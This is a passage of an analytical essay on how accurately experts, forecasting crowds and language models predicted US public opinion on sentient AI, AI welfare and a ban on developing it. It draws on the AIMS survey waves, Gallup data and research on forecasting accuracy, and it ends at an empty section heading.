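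Many of those people must have been supporters. If 66% of people support a policy and 80% underestimate its support, at least 46% must do both, which is 70% of the supporters. Supporters may still have given higher estimates than opponents did, which would fit the sample-of-one argument. But most supporters underestimated how many people agreed with them, which is the opposite of false consensus as usually defined.

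Politicians make a similar mistake. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) used surveys from 2012 and 2014 to compare 3,765 US state politicians' estimates of their constituents' opinions on nine issues with actual opinion in each district. Politicians from both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans more so. False consensus can account for the Republicans' errors but not easily for the Democrats', since a Democrat who overestimates support for conservative policies is usually underestimating support for their own side.

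The same bias appears outside the United States. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2024) found it in a majority of the 866 representatives they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland (*Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?*).

Unelected elites seem to make different errors. Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, found that people such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists also misjudged public opinion, but not in one ideological direction. They tended to think the public agreed with them, whatever their party or occupation.

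The AIMS designers' jobs are more like those of the people in this last study, but their errors on moral concern look more like the Democrats'. Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians may misjudge public opinion because of who contacts them, since Republican citizens had been especially likely to get in touch. Researchers who study rights for machines could be misled in a similar way. They probably hear more often from colleagues who object and people who find the idea funny than from the third or so of Americans who would mildly agree with it if asked. This is speculation, but it would explain how people could overestimate opposition to a cause they favour.

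The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Broockman and Skovron's benchmark for public opinion also came from surveys, so some of the politicians' apparent errors may reflect question wording. A legislator who estimates how many voters would actively support a gun law may give a lower figure than a poll that includes everyone who favors it even weakly. Second, if the designers had greatly underestimated how common moral concern for AIs is, they should have missed badly on most of the nine statements about how people should treat AIs, but seven of the nine results fell within their predicted ranges.

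### What specialists know about machines

People who know a subject well can find it hard to imagine how it looks to someone who doesn't. A specialist who regards current AI as software with no inner life might expect nearly everyone else to rate its feelings at zero. The specialist should have less trouble predicting how people rate its reasoning, because programs visibly solve problems. This matches the designers' forecasts on mind perception, which were right about rationality and analytical thinking but too low on feelings and emotions. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, also treat the two kinds of attribution as distinct, so predicting one correctly may not help a forecaster predict the other.

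Other researchers have also been surprised by how readily the public attributes consciousness to AI. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 US residents about ChatGPT, and only a third thought it definitely had no subjective experience. The researchers called the public's attributions "somewhat surprising", given that experts consider such systems highly unlikely to be conscious. But expert opinion makes this surprising only if one expects the public to hold roughly the same view. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a survey of 1,736 people in Poland, found that 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT.

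Respondents in both surveys used a scale from 1 to 100, and someone with serious doubts could still choose a number above the bottom, so these figures don't mean that most people think ChatGPT is conscious. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* described the American result as showing that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans", a much stronger claim than the answers support.

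When asked for a verdict instead of a rating, the public looks no more credulous than AI researchers. Dreksler and colleagues asked for the earliest year in which an AI system was more likely than not to have various capacities.

| Capacity | Group | Already, in 2024 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | AI researchers | 6% | 26% |
| Emotions | The public | 5% | 52% |
| Pleasure, pain and similar states | AI researchers | 11% | 21% |
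| Pleasure, pain and similar states | The public | 6% | 47% |

An expert could know that only about 5% of Americans think AI systems probably have emotions and still be badly wrong about the AIMS slider. If 5% of respondents moved the slider to 100 and everyone else left it at 0, the average would be 5. The actual average for emotions in 2021 was 34. The two surveys used different samples in different years, but the contrast suggests that many people gave AIs a middling score for something they would have rejected in a yes-or-no question. The designers may have failed to anticipate these middling scores, rather than a widespread conviction that robots have feelings.

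Specialists may also have narrower ideas about why a machine would deserve concern. Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers and the public how much different capacities matter in deciding whether an entity deserves moral consideration. The two groups gave similar weight to the capacity for pleasure and pain, which 41% of researchers and 39% of the public said counts "a great deal". But 31% of researchers said that intelligence doesn't count at all, compared with only 14% of the public. For perception and awareness, the figures were 22% and 8%. Most of the public (59%) also thought that AI systems were probably already intelligent.

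Some people think an intelligent or aware machine deserves some consideration even if it can't suffer. A specialist might overlook them by assuming that few people will care about current AIs' welfare because few believe these AIs can suffer. It may be relevant that the designers misjudged only two of the nine statements on how people should treat AIs, and that those were the only two that didn't mention sentience.

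I would treat this explanation with caution. Respondents answered the question about moral consideration after a series of questions about AI and subjective experience, which could have influenced their answers. One of the two missed statements was about blackmailing people by threatening AIs they care about, and a person could agree with it purely out of concern for the people. The explanation also doesn't account for the crowd's error on the ban, which had little to do with attributing feelings to machines.

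### Picturing the wrong people

Forecasters who spend their days online among graduates may think of them when they imagine the public. The Prolific comparison in Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* gives this some support, because a forecaster who pictured Prolific's more educated and liberal users would have guessed too low on both moral concern and perceived threat.

However, this effect is too small to explain the crowd's errors. Support for a ban was only 9 points lower on Prolific than in the main sample, so a forecaster who assumed Prolific users were typical of the country would have been off by about a quarter of the crowd's 33 points. Education explains little of the rest, since more educated people in the Polish survey were only slightly more sceptical about ChatGPT's consciousness.

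Experience with AI may even work the other way. Colombatto and Fleming found that the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. In Dreksler and colleagues' public sample, frequent users of generative AI were more supportive of protecting AI systems' welfare and more opposed to banning systems with subjective experience. Someone who pictured a nation of keen AI users should therefore have underestimated support for the ban but overestimated support for AI welfare, where the crowd made its worst forecast. These results all postdate ChatGPT's release, so they may not apply to the people a forecaster would have pictured in 2021.

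### Starting from a figure near zero

In early 2022, no major party was campaigning for robot rights, and few Americans had ever mentioned the subject to a pollster. A forecaster might have started by assuming that almost nobody cared about AI welfare, then raised the estimate a little to allow for people who would agree when prompted. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for staying too close to a starting figure.

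This explanation fits all five of the crowd's forecasts. The crowd guessed far too low on the ban, legal rights and AI welfare, which were new proposals or causes with no visible following. It was nearly right about harm to future generations and the possibility of sentience, which were familiar from films, news and earlier surveys. The explanation also doesn't depend on what the forecasters thought about AI, so it can apply to both sceptical Metaculus users and sympathetic researchers.

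The designers' results fit this explanation less well. They predicted opinion well on statements about cruelty to sentient AIs, where earlier research had found that people favoured protection, and badly on whether AI welfare is among the most important social issues, where they had little evidence to draw on. But two of the questions they misjudged, on machines' feelings and emotions, came from an earlier study. The specialists' difficulty in imagining half-hearted answers explains those errors better than a lack of precedent does.

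Anchoring is also hard to separate from the effect of the questionnaire. Forecasters who start from the number of committed supporters and adjust too little will underestimate how many uncommitted people tick "somewhat agree". Their error then reflects both the low starting point and the wording that counted those people as supporters.

Unlike false consensus, this explanation predicts that forecasters' errors on the same questions will shrink once the first survey is published, even if their own opinions stay the same, because they will no longer need to start from zero.

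## How well opinion and social change are predicted in general

The AIMS record comes from one questionnaire and two groups of forecasters, so its errors could be specific to them. Other researchers have collected tens of thousands of forecasts of experiments, social trends and opinion polls, and checked many against the results. These checks show which of the AIMS errors are common and how often forecasters also guess too low on subjects other than sentient machines.

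### Forecasts of experimental results

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested whether academics can predict what makes people work harder. Participants did a real task under different incentives. Some were piece rates, which pay a fixed amount per unit of output, and others were non-monetary. The researchers asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of 15 such treatments, then asked PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample the same questions.

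The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the results. As a group, experts were more accurate than non-experts, but no better at ranking the treatments. The experts' accuracy was unrelated to their citations, academic rank, field or experience with the setting.

Ranking seems to take the least expertise. The Metaculus crowd also ranked its four agree-or-disagree statements correctly, but its predictions of the level of agreement on three of them were off by more than 20 points.

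A much larger collection of forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask people to predict the findings of their studies. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed all 100 projects posted there from 2020 to 2024. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of them had results to compare with the forecasts. According to the platform, more than 4,700 people made these forecasts.

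On average, the forecasters overestimated treatment effects (the difference an intervention makes), but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. For example, if forecasters expect three interventions to raise an outcome by 4, 8 and 12 points, and the real increases are 2, 4 and 6, halving the forecasts would make them exactly right. DellaVigna and Vivalt therefore recommend shrinking such forecasts and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before.

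Behavioural scientists are similarly optimistic about their own field. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that their predictions were consistently no better than simple heuristics and models, and often worse. They overestimated how well behavioural interventions work, how much phenomena such as time discounting (valuing a reward less the longer the wait) affect people, and how often published psychology findings replicate. Enthusiasm for the subject may explain these overestimates, but it can't explain why the AIMS designers underestimated support for the cause they work on.

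Forecasts that are too extreme can lead to both overestimated effects and underestimated agreement, even though these look like opposite mistakes. A forecast that 3.7% of people will agree with a statement is extreme in this sense. Moving each of the Metaculus crowd's five AIMS medians halfway towards 50% would have cut its average error from 18 percentage points to 10, but would have made its two good forecasts worse. The choice of halfway relies on hindsight, however, and experiments on treatment effects give little guidance on how far to move a forecast of a survey result.

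Effects are also easier to predict than levels because an experimenter compares groups who answered under the same conditions, so anything that raises both groups' answers equally drops out. Suppose 40% of one group and 52% of another agree with a statement, and acquiescence accounts for 5 points of each figure. The true levels are 35% and 47%, but the difference is still 12 points. Someone who forecasts a single agreement rate has to get those 5 points right. The AIMS forecasters were predicting levels, so a good record on the Social Science Prediction Platform would not have guaranteed that they did well.

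### Whom to trust

Expertise and experience improved forecasters' accuracy only a little in the data that DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the field of a particular study made no difference. Repeat forecasters in general were no more accurate than others, although a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was.

People who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate. This is a separate problem from overprecision, since everyone could be overconfident while the most confident people were still the most accurate. A planner who chose the more confident of two conflicting forecasters would have picked the less accurate one more often than not.

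Past accuracy was a better guide. People who did well on one study tended to do well on others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt could identify a group of "superforecasters" among them. Choosing people with good records may therefore improve a panel. But on most of the AIMS questions, Metaculus' own model, which gave more weight to users with better records, did slightly worse than the ordinary community prediction.

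### What averaging removes

In DellaVigna and Pope's most quoted result, the experts' average forecast beat 96% of the individual forecasts. This is a strong case for asking many people instead of one, but it is less informative about whether the average will be close to the truth.

Each forecaster's error has one part that everyone shares and another that is peculiar to the individual. Averaging the forecasts of n people leaves the shared part alone and reduces the individual part:

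typical error of the average = √(shared error² + individual spread² ÷ n)

The table uses invented figures, with an individual spread of 10 percentage points.

| Forecasters | Typical error if the shared error is 2 points | Typical error if the shared error is 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 20.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 20.0 |

Averaging removes most of the error in the middle column and hardly any in the last one. Even so, an average with a large shared error can beat nearly every individual if the test has enough questions. For example, if the shared error on each of 15 questions is as large as the individual spread, the average would be closer to the truth than only about 52% of individuals on any single question, but would have a lower mean squared error than about 97% of them over all 15. The percentage rises because few individuals are lucky on enough questions to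 beat the average overall. This example assumes that individual errors are bell-shaped and independent from one question to the next.

A figure like 96% therefore mainly shows that individual errors were large and cancelled out. The accuracy of the experts' average in this experiment is a separate finding, and it depended on the experts sharing few mistakes. Because members of the Metaculus crowd shared mistakes, their combined forecasts missed three results badly, even though they beat the typical member every time.

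Forecasters can't see their shared error in advance, and their agreement doesn't reveal it. If a hundred people all guess between 5% and 15%, they may share good information or the same wrong idea. Adding people who think differently helps more than adding people who think alike, provided the new people know something about the subject.

### Forecasts of social trends

Forecasting a social trend is closer to forecasting opinion, because both concern a level that changes over time. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, ran two tournaments on ideological preferences, political polarisation, life satisfaction, sentiment on social media, and racial and gender–career bias. The organisers gave teams historical data on each subject and asked for monthly forecasts for the coming year. In the first tournament, 86 teams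 submitted 359 forecasts. Six months later, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts in the second, in which teams could revise their earlier forecasts using new data.

The organisers compared the scientists with three simple statistical models that a person could apply without knowing what the data measure. Suppose an index has stood at 40, 42, 44 and 46 in the past four months. The first model predicts the historical mean, 43. The second is a random walk, which predicts that the index will stay at 46, its latest value. The third is a linear regression, which extends the straight-line trend to 48.

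The Forecasting Collaborative found that the social scientists were, on average, no more accurate than the models or the aggregate forecasts of 802 members of the public. The comparison with the models is stronger evidence than the one with the public, which is a little unfair to the scientists because averaging helped the public's forecasts. A typical scientist could have been more accurate than a typical member of the public and still only have matched the public's combined forecast.

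The scientists were more accurate if they had expertise in the subject they were forecasting, were interdisciplinary, used simpler models and relied on earlier data. Expertise hadn't helped on the Social Science Prediction Platform. This may be because someone who has studied political polarisation for years knows how much the usual measures tend to move in twelve months and can apply that directly to the next twelve. A specialist asked about a new experiment has no past values of the same quantity to go on.

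None of the three simple models could have forecast the results of the 2021 AIMS survey, because most of its questions had no past values. When there is no simple statistical alternative to human judgement, even inaccurate experts may be the best source available.

### Will Americans name AI as the country's biggest problem?

One forecast about public opinion on AI can draw on a long series of past results. Every month the polling company Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. Gallup then sorts the answers into categories, one of which is "advancement of computers/technology".

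The website AI Digest included this measure in a survey about how AI would develop in 2025. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Respondents predicted the average of the last four monthly Gallup figures available at the end of 2025, according to *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a prediction market on the same question.

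Most of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years of it. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

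These people also forecast AI systems' scores on five benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and the combined revenue of three AI companies, so we can see whether knowing about the technology helped them predict public opinion.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Earlier value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
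| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

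The median forecast was closer to the result than the earlier value was in the first six rows, but further away in the last. For that row, a persistence forecast, which repeats the last value, would have missed by about a quarter of a percentage point, while the forecasters missed by nearly one and a half. They expected a fivefold rise in the share of Americans naming technology. The share rose only slightly, and even that may have been sampling error. If Gallup interviews about 1,000 people a month, the difference between two four-month averages of this size has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, slightly more than the change.

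Epoch AI suggests that many respondents didn't think hard about the exact number and chose a round one, such as 1% or 2%. Those who guessed above 5% sometimes explained that job losses or safety concerns would make AI a major public issue during the year. The author compares the pattern to economists' common complaint that technologists overestimate the importance of their own technology.

This error is the opposite of the one in the AIMS tests. The Metaculus crowd's forecast of 3.7% for the AIMS statement on AI welfare was far too low, while the 2% forecast for Gallup's question, from a group that probably shared some of that crowd's outlook, was too high. The two forecasts were similar even though the AIMS statement brought AI to people's attention and Gallup's question requires them to think of it themselves. The forecasters seem not to have allowed enough for this difference.

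The size of the overestimate doesn't mean much, because there was little room for an underestimate. When the latest value is 0.38%, a forecaster can guess too high by any amount but too low by only a fraction of a percentage point. But a small chance of a large rise doesn't justify the forecast. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the combined forecast was the median of each person's own median. Someone who saw a 10% chance of a jump to 15%, and otherwise expected little change, should have given a median of about 0.4%.

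Some participants foresaw this. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped analyse the survey, reports that its staff did particularly well on this question compared with other participants. They work on rapid AI progress and its dangers, so people absorbed in the subject can still forecast well how little others think about it.

### Forecasts that are still open

Gallup (2026) and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* show that 1% of respondents named technology as the most important problem in four of the ten monthly polls from December 2025 to September 2026, and fewer than 0.5% did in the other six. In September 2026, 1% named technology, 30% the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration.

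Forecasters on Metaculus expect a large change by January 2028. In October 2025, four months after the question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) opened, their estimate was 19.3%. By July 2026 it had fallen to 11.7%, from 96 forecasters. Users had argued for a low figure because the public is preoccupied with the economy, immigration and government, and because technology had stayed below 0.5% despite the previous three years of AI news.

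Even 11.7% would be about twelve times the September 2026 figure, and would put technology roughly level with the economy in general. The forecasters on AI Digest's survey made the same kind of prediction for 2025 and were wrong. But they were forecasting one year ahead, and public priorities can change quickly in response to events. In Gallup's polling, mentions of economic problems of all kinds rose from 25% in September 2007 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. A forecaster who assumed in 2007 that the figure would stay the same would have been wrong by about 60 points.

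Gallup's categories could also keep its figure low even if AI caused widespread hardship. A person who loses a job to an AI system may well answer "unemployment", which Gallup counts in a different category. A forecaster therefore has to predict how people will describe their troubles, as well as how much trouble AI will cause.

AI Digest and AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, accepting forecasts until 25 January, and again asked about public opinion. One new question asked forecasters to predict net sentiment in YouGov polls on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, meaning the percentage who say the benefits are greater minus the percentage who say the drawbacks are. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, a play-money market on the same question, put the chance of a negative figure at 86%. They were much less sure how negative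 it would be, giving roughly equal chances to a result between 0 and −10 points, between −10 and −20, and between −20 and −30.

Spreading the probability in this way is sensible, but a forecast this wide is of limited use to a planner. A country where opinion is 5 points negative is nearly evenly divided, while at 30 points negative, a clear majority of those who take a side are against AI.

Forecasters can also be asked to predict one another's answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed experts since June 2025. Its first three rounds covered general AI progress, AI in scientific discovery, and the adoption of AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One question was which of several scenarios would best match the state of AI in 2030. Measurement can't settle this, so LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario when the time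 came.

A reader commented under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that the first version of the report had presented the experts' answers as probabilities. The panel's organisers then changed the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the "rapid" scenario. An expert could give that answer while being certain that rapid progress won't happen, if they expected 23% of their colleagues to disagree. Even professionals can easily mistake a forecast of opinion for the probability of an event, so anyone who collects such forecasts has to watch for this.

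### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have begun using language models to predict how people will respond in surveys and experiments. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) describes these models as popular prediction tools in empirical social science. A researcher can either ask the model to forecast a result directly, as one would ask an expert, or have it answer the questionnaire many times as different people and count the answers.

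The best-known test is a 2024 working paper by Hewitt and colleagues. As *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) summarises it, GPT-4 could predict which way a treatment would shift people's responses and which treatments would have larger effects, often more reliably than human experts. The experiments covered many social science topics. Some were unpublished, which rules out the possibility that GPT-4 was recalling their published results from its training data, as it might have done for the others.

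An unpublished study can still be about a familiar subject. A model trained on thousands of studies of how people respond to political messages needs little new knowledge to predict the result of another. A survey on the moral treatment of sentient machines was harder to predict in 2021, because much less had been written on the subject. GPT-4's success was also in predicting treatment effects, which are easier to predict than levels for the same reasons that apply to human forecasters.

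The review reports that models predicted the outcomes of economic field experiments fairly well but had blind spots on subjects involving gender, ethnicity or social norms. It also describes work by Aher and colleagues, who had models act as participants in classic economics and psychology experiments. The models reproduced some findings but systematically distorted others. Simulating more respondents wouldn't remove these distortions, just as adding people to a crowd doesn't remove an error they all share.

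Training a model on real people's responses can reduce the distortion. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They then fine-tuned (further trained) an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on data of this kind. On studies the model had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the original model's and 13% better than those of GPT-4o, a larger commercial model.

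Forecasts of an agreement rate should aim to match the whole distribution of answers, because distributions with the same average can have different agreement rates. If the six AIMS answers are scored from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 6 for "strongly agree", and 60% of people somewhat agree with a statement while 40% strongly disagree, the average is 2.8 and the agreement rate is 60%. If 36% strongly agree and 64% strongly disagree, the average is still 2.8, but the agreement rate is 36%. A model that reliably predicted averages could therefore miss the published agreement rate by 24 percentage points.

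Kolluri and colleagues report a relative improvement, so a forecaster can't work out from it how many percentage points of error to allow for. Testing on unseen studies is also less demanding than testing on unseen topics, because a new study may resemble several in the training data.

The 2021 AIMS results are no longer suitable for testing current models, which may have learned them in training. A fair test would need either a model whose training data ended before March 2022, when Sentience Institute published the results, or a new survey with questions nobody has asked before. A new survey would also allow a direct comparison with human experts, if both sets of forecasts were recorded before fieldwork began.

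## Predicting how opinion will change

The forecasters of 2021 and 2022 had to guess the level of support on questions that pollsters had barely asked before. After Sentience Institute published the first AIMS results, anyone predicting the second survey could start from those results and only had to judge how much each answer would change.

The simplest way to predict future opinion is a persistence forecast, which assumes that the next survey will get the same result as the last one. It requires no knowledge of AI or of the public. The last result already includes the effects of the questionnaire, such as people's tendency to agree with statements and the lack of a neutral answer, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how much these raise support for a ban.

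### Two more waves of AIMS

Sentience Institute repeated the survey with 1,169 US adults in April and May 2023 and with 1,099 in November and December 2024. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) compares the first two waves, and Pauketat and colleagues report the 2024 results. Each error in the table is the new result minus the one before it.

| AIMS question | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | Persistence error, 2023 | Persistence error, 2024 |
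|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI already exists ("yes") | 18.1% | 18.8% | 17% | +0.7 | −1.8 |
| Sentient AI is possible ("yes") | 34.8% | 38.2% | 35% | +3.4 | −3.2 |
| Supports a global ban on developing it | 57.7% | 61.5% | 66% | +3.8 | +4.5 |

Predicting no change worked about as well for other statements in 2023. Support for legal rights went from 37.2% to 37.7%. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 74.9% to 71.1%, and agreement that they deserve to be in the moral circle fell from 48.3% to 44.6%. Across all nine comparisons, the average error was 2.8 percentage points. On the ban, predicting no change was off by about 4 points in 2023, whereas the Metaculus crowd had been off by 33 on the first result.

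An earlier survey result doesn't always improve forecasts this much. With no AIMS result to go on, the crowd's forecast of the share of people who think sentient AI is possible was off by 3.8 points. Assuming no change since the previous survey gave an error of 3.4 points on the same question in 2023. The first survey helped most on proposals whose support forecasters had badly misjudged.

Part of each miss is sampling luck, which now comes from two surveys instead of one. Weighting left effective samples of 942 in 2021 and 1,109 in 2023, so for a result near 50% the 95% margin of error on the change is

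1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 942 + 0.25 ÷ 1,109) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4 points. All nine changes are within that margin or barely outside it. Support for the ban is the exception over the longer period, because its rise of 8 points from 2021 to 2024 is too large for luck to be a good explanation.

A forecaster with two waves of data could also have averaged them or extended the trend, as did the simple models that were as accurate as social scientists elsewhere. The trend forecasts below account for the gaps between waves, which were about 17 and 19 months.

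| AIMS question | Average of 2021 and 2023 | Repeat of 2023 | Trend extended | 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI already exists | 18.5% | 18.8% | 19.6% | 17% |
| Sentient AI is possible | 36.5% | 38.2% | 42.0% | 35% |
| Supports a ban | 59.6% | 61.5% | 65.7% | 66% |
| Average miss | 3.1 points | 3.2 points | 3.3 points | |

The three methods were equally accurate overall but erred on different questions. The trend forecast was almost exactly right on the ban but 7 points too high on whether sentient AI is possible. An expert who could have predicted which of the two rises would continue would have beaten all three methods, but the rises looked nearly identical in 2023.

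A forecast range of 4 points either side of the previous result would have contained eight of the nine results. I chose that width after seeing the answers, and nine related changes are a small sample, so a careful forecaster would use a somewhat wider range. That range would still be far narrower than the 27 points the designers allowed for their statement about blackmail in 2021, and more likely to be right.

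Predicting that opinion will stay the same works only if the pollster's methods stay the same too. In late 2024, 11% of Pauketat and colleagues' Prolific sample said that sentient AI already existed and 41% said it was possible, compared with 17% and 35% of the main sample. Switching the source of respondents changed each figure by 6 points, whereas over three years the first had changed by about 1 point and the second by less than half a point.

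### What changed after ChatGPT

Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices across the first two waves, leaving out demographic questions, and found statistically significant changes in only nine. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those waves, in November 2022. Someone who had known in 2021 that a fluent chatbot was about to become famous might well have expected opinions on machine sentience to shift a lot.

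With 93 comparisons, four or five would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if nothing had changed. The researchers therefore used a correction that sets a stricter standard as the number of tests grows. The 2023 rise in support for the ban had a p-value of 0.046, which would normally count as significant but just missed the corrected cutoff. The other 84 comparisons don't prove that opinion stayed the same, because small real shifts could also have failed the test.

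People felt more threatened by AIs in 2023 than in 2021, and they gave a higher chance that AIs will be sentient within 100 years. Moral concern for animal-like companion robots rose, and people reported seeing more stories about AI. They also attributed more mental abilities to current AIs, particularly analytical thinking, seemingly because of ChatGPT. But the share who thought that sentient AI already existed hardly changed.

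Shifting standards could help to explain this. Caviola and Saad suspect that if some people had read a description of today's language models ten years ago, they would have thought such systems more likely to have experiences than they think now. If people raise the standard each time a machine meets it, a forecaster who expects belief in AI sentience to rise with AI's abilities will guess too high.

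Predicting no change worked worst for the timing of sentient AI. The median estimate fell from 10 years in 2021 to 5 in 2023, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A change in the instructions may have contributed. In 2021 respondents typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "already", and in 2023 the researchers swapped the two codes. Anyone who skimmed the instructions and typed 0 to mean "now" would have been left out of the 2021 median but counted as zero years in 2023, which would lower the median even if nobody had changed their mind.

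Moral concern for sentient AIs in general did not rise along with perceived threat. The declines on the respect and moral circle statements were too small to be statistically significant, but Pauketat and colleagues noticed a similar drift in support for protective policies. They speculate that attention to the dangers of AI may reduce concern for its welfare. A forecaster in 2021 who expected more publicity to bring more sympathy would have been wrong about the direction of change on several of these statements.

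### Society ten years after the first digital mind

Forecasters can't predict the reaction to an event that hasn't happened by assuming that opinion will stay the same. Caviola and Saad asked their 67 experts to imagine society ten years after the creation of the first digital mind and estimate what the public would think.

| What the experts estimated | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half of answers |
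|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citizens who believe digital minds exist | 60% | 62.5% | 20.1 points | 27.5 points |
| Share who think digital minds should have basic protection from harm | 50% | 51.7% | 23.8 points | 33.5 points |
| Share who think they should also have civil rights, such as self-ownership | 30% | 32.3% | 23.1 points | 25 points |
| Chance that their rights become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics | 37.5% | 43.5% | 30.6 points | 58.8 points |

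The first three rows are shares of the public, and the last is the probability of an event. Only a tenth of the experts expected a majority to favour civil rights. The experts disagreed widely about political attention, with the middle half of their answers spanning nearly 60 points of the scale.

For a fifth question, the experts predicted how accurately the typical citizen with an opinion would judge the total capacity of digital minds to benefit or suffer harm. On a scale from 1 (strongly underestimates) through 4 (about right) to 7 (strongly overestimates), the median answer was 2. Their reasons included the treatment of farmed animals and people's difficulty in grasping large numbers. This forecast is harder to check than the others because doing so requires knowing the true capacity as well as what citizens believe.

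Because the experts disagreed, their typical error can't fall below a certain size. If exactly 62.5% of citizens come to believe in digital minds, the experts' average will be perfect, but the typical expert will still be wrong by 20 points. For civil rights, the typical expert will be wrong by at least 23 points. These figures measure how much the experts differed from one another. Each expert gave a single best guess without a range, so we can't tell how unsure any of them was or calculate how often their ranges would have contained the correct answer.

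All these estimates assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, so that everyone was answering about the same scenario. "Citizens" here means biological human adults living in countries where digital minds exist.

The 60% is therefore not a forecast that most people will believe in conscious AI by 2050. The median expert gave a 40% chance that digital minds of any type would exist by 2040, so by that estimate the assumed scenario is less likely than not. The question also leaves out scenarios in which the public comes to believe in digital minds that don't exist, and planners may need to prepare for those just as much.

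The forecasts also depend on which experts were asked. Caviola and Saad found them through digital-minds research groups, academic networks, AI policy organisations and professional contacts, and by approaching people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. Most participants reported some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the website LessWrong, communities that tend to take digital minds seriously. About a quarter of the 67 participants didn't answer the questions on public opinion. Anthis and Pauketat, two of the four AIMS designers, were among the participants who agreed to be named.

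In *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a PRISM podcast interview, Caviola offered some reassurance about this selection, saying that AI researchers whom another team had recruited through their publications gave similar estimates of when digital minds would arrive. Because those estimates concern the technology, the agreement doesn't show that either group understands the public. Caviola also called the study "probably the most speculative forecasting survey that has ever been conducted".

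### Guessing what colleagues will answer

Caviola and Saad could check one part of the survey against actual results. They asked each expert to guess the median answer of their own professional group to two questions: how likely digital minds are by 2040, and what share of citizens will believe in them. The accuracy of these guesses affected the experts' pay. The table gives each group's average guess, followed by its actual median.

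| Group | Chance of digital minds by 2040: guess, actual | Citizens who will believe: guess, actual |
|---|---|---|
| Digital-minds researchers | 42%, 50.5% | 46.6%, 55% |
| AI research and policy | 32%, 50% | 53.9%, 57.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and social science | 33.2%, 35% | 61.7%, 66% |
| Professional forecasters | 30.4%, 15% | 57.5%, 64% |

On timing, the AI group underestimated its colleagues' answers by 18 points, while the seven forecasters overestimated theirs by 15. On public belief, all four groups guessed below the actual median, but by no more than 9 points, and none of these gaps was statistically significant. Experts seem to have slightly underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about public acceptance.

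Experts' accuracy in predicting their colleagues' forecasts isn't evidence that they can predict public opinion. Suppose every expert in a group expects 60% of citizens to believe in digital minds and guesses that their colleagues expect the same. Their guesses about each other would be perfect even if only 15% of citizens came to believe in digital minds, because they would all have made the same error.

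Caviola and Saad add that a good peer forecaster may just have been good at working out who else was taking the survey. They compared peer accuracy with the experts' other answers, using about 50 correlations. Four were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The better peer forecasters did tend to expect digital minds to multiply faster, but that is a prediction about technology rather than public opinion.

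### Should the experts' estimates be higher?

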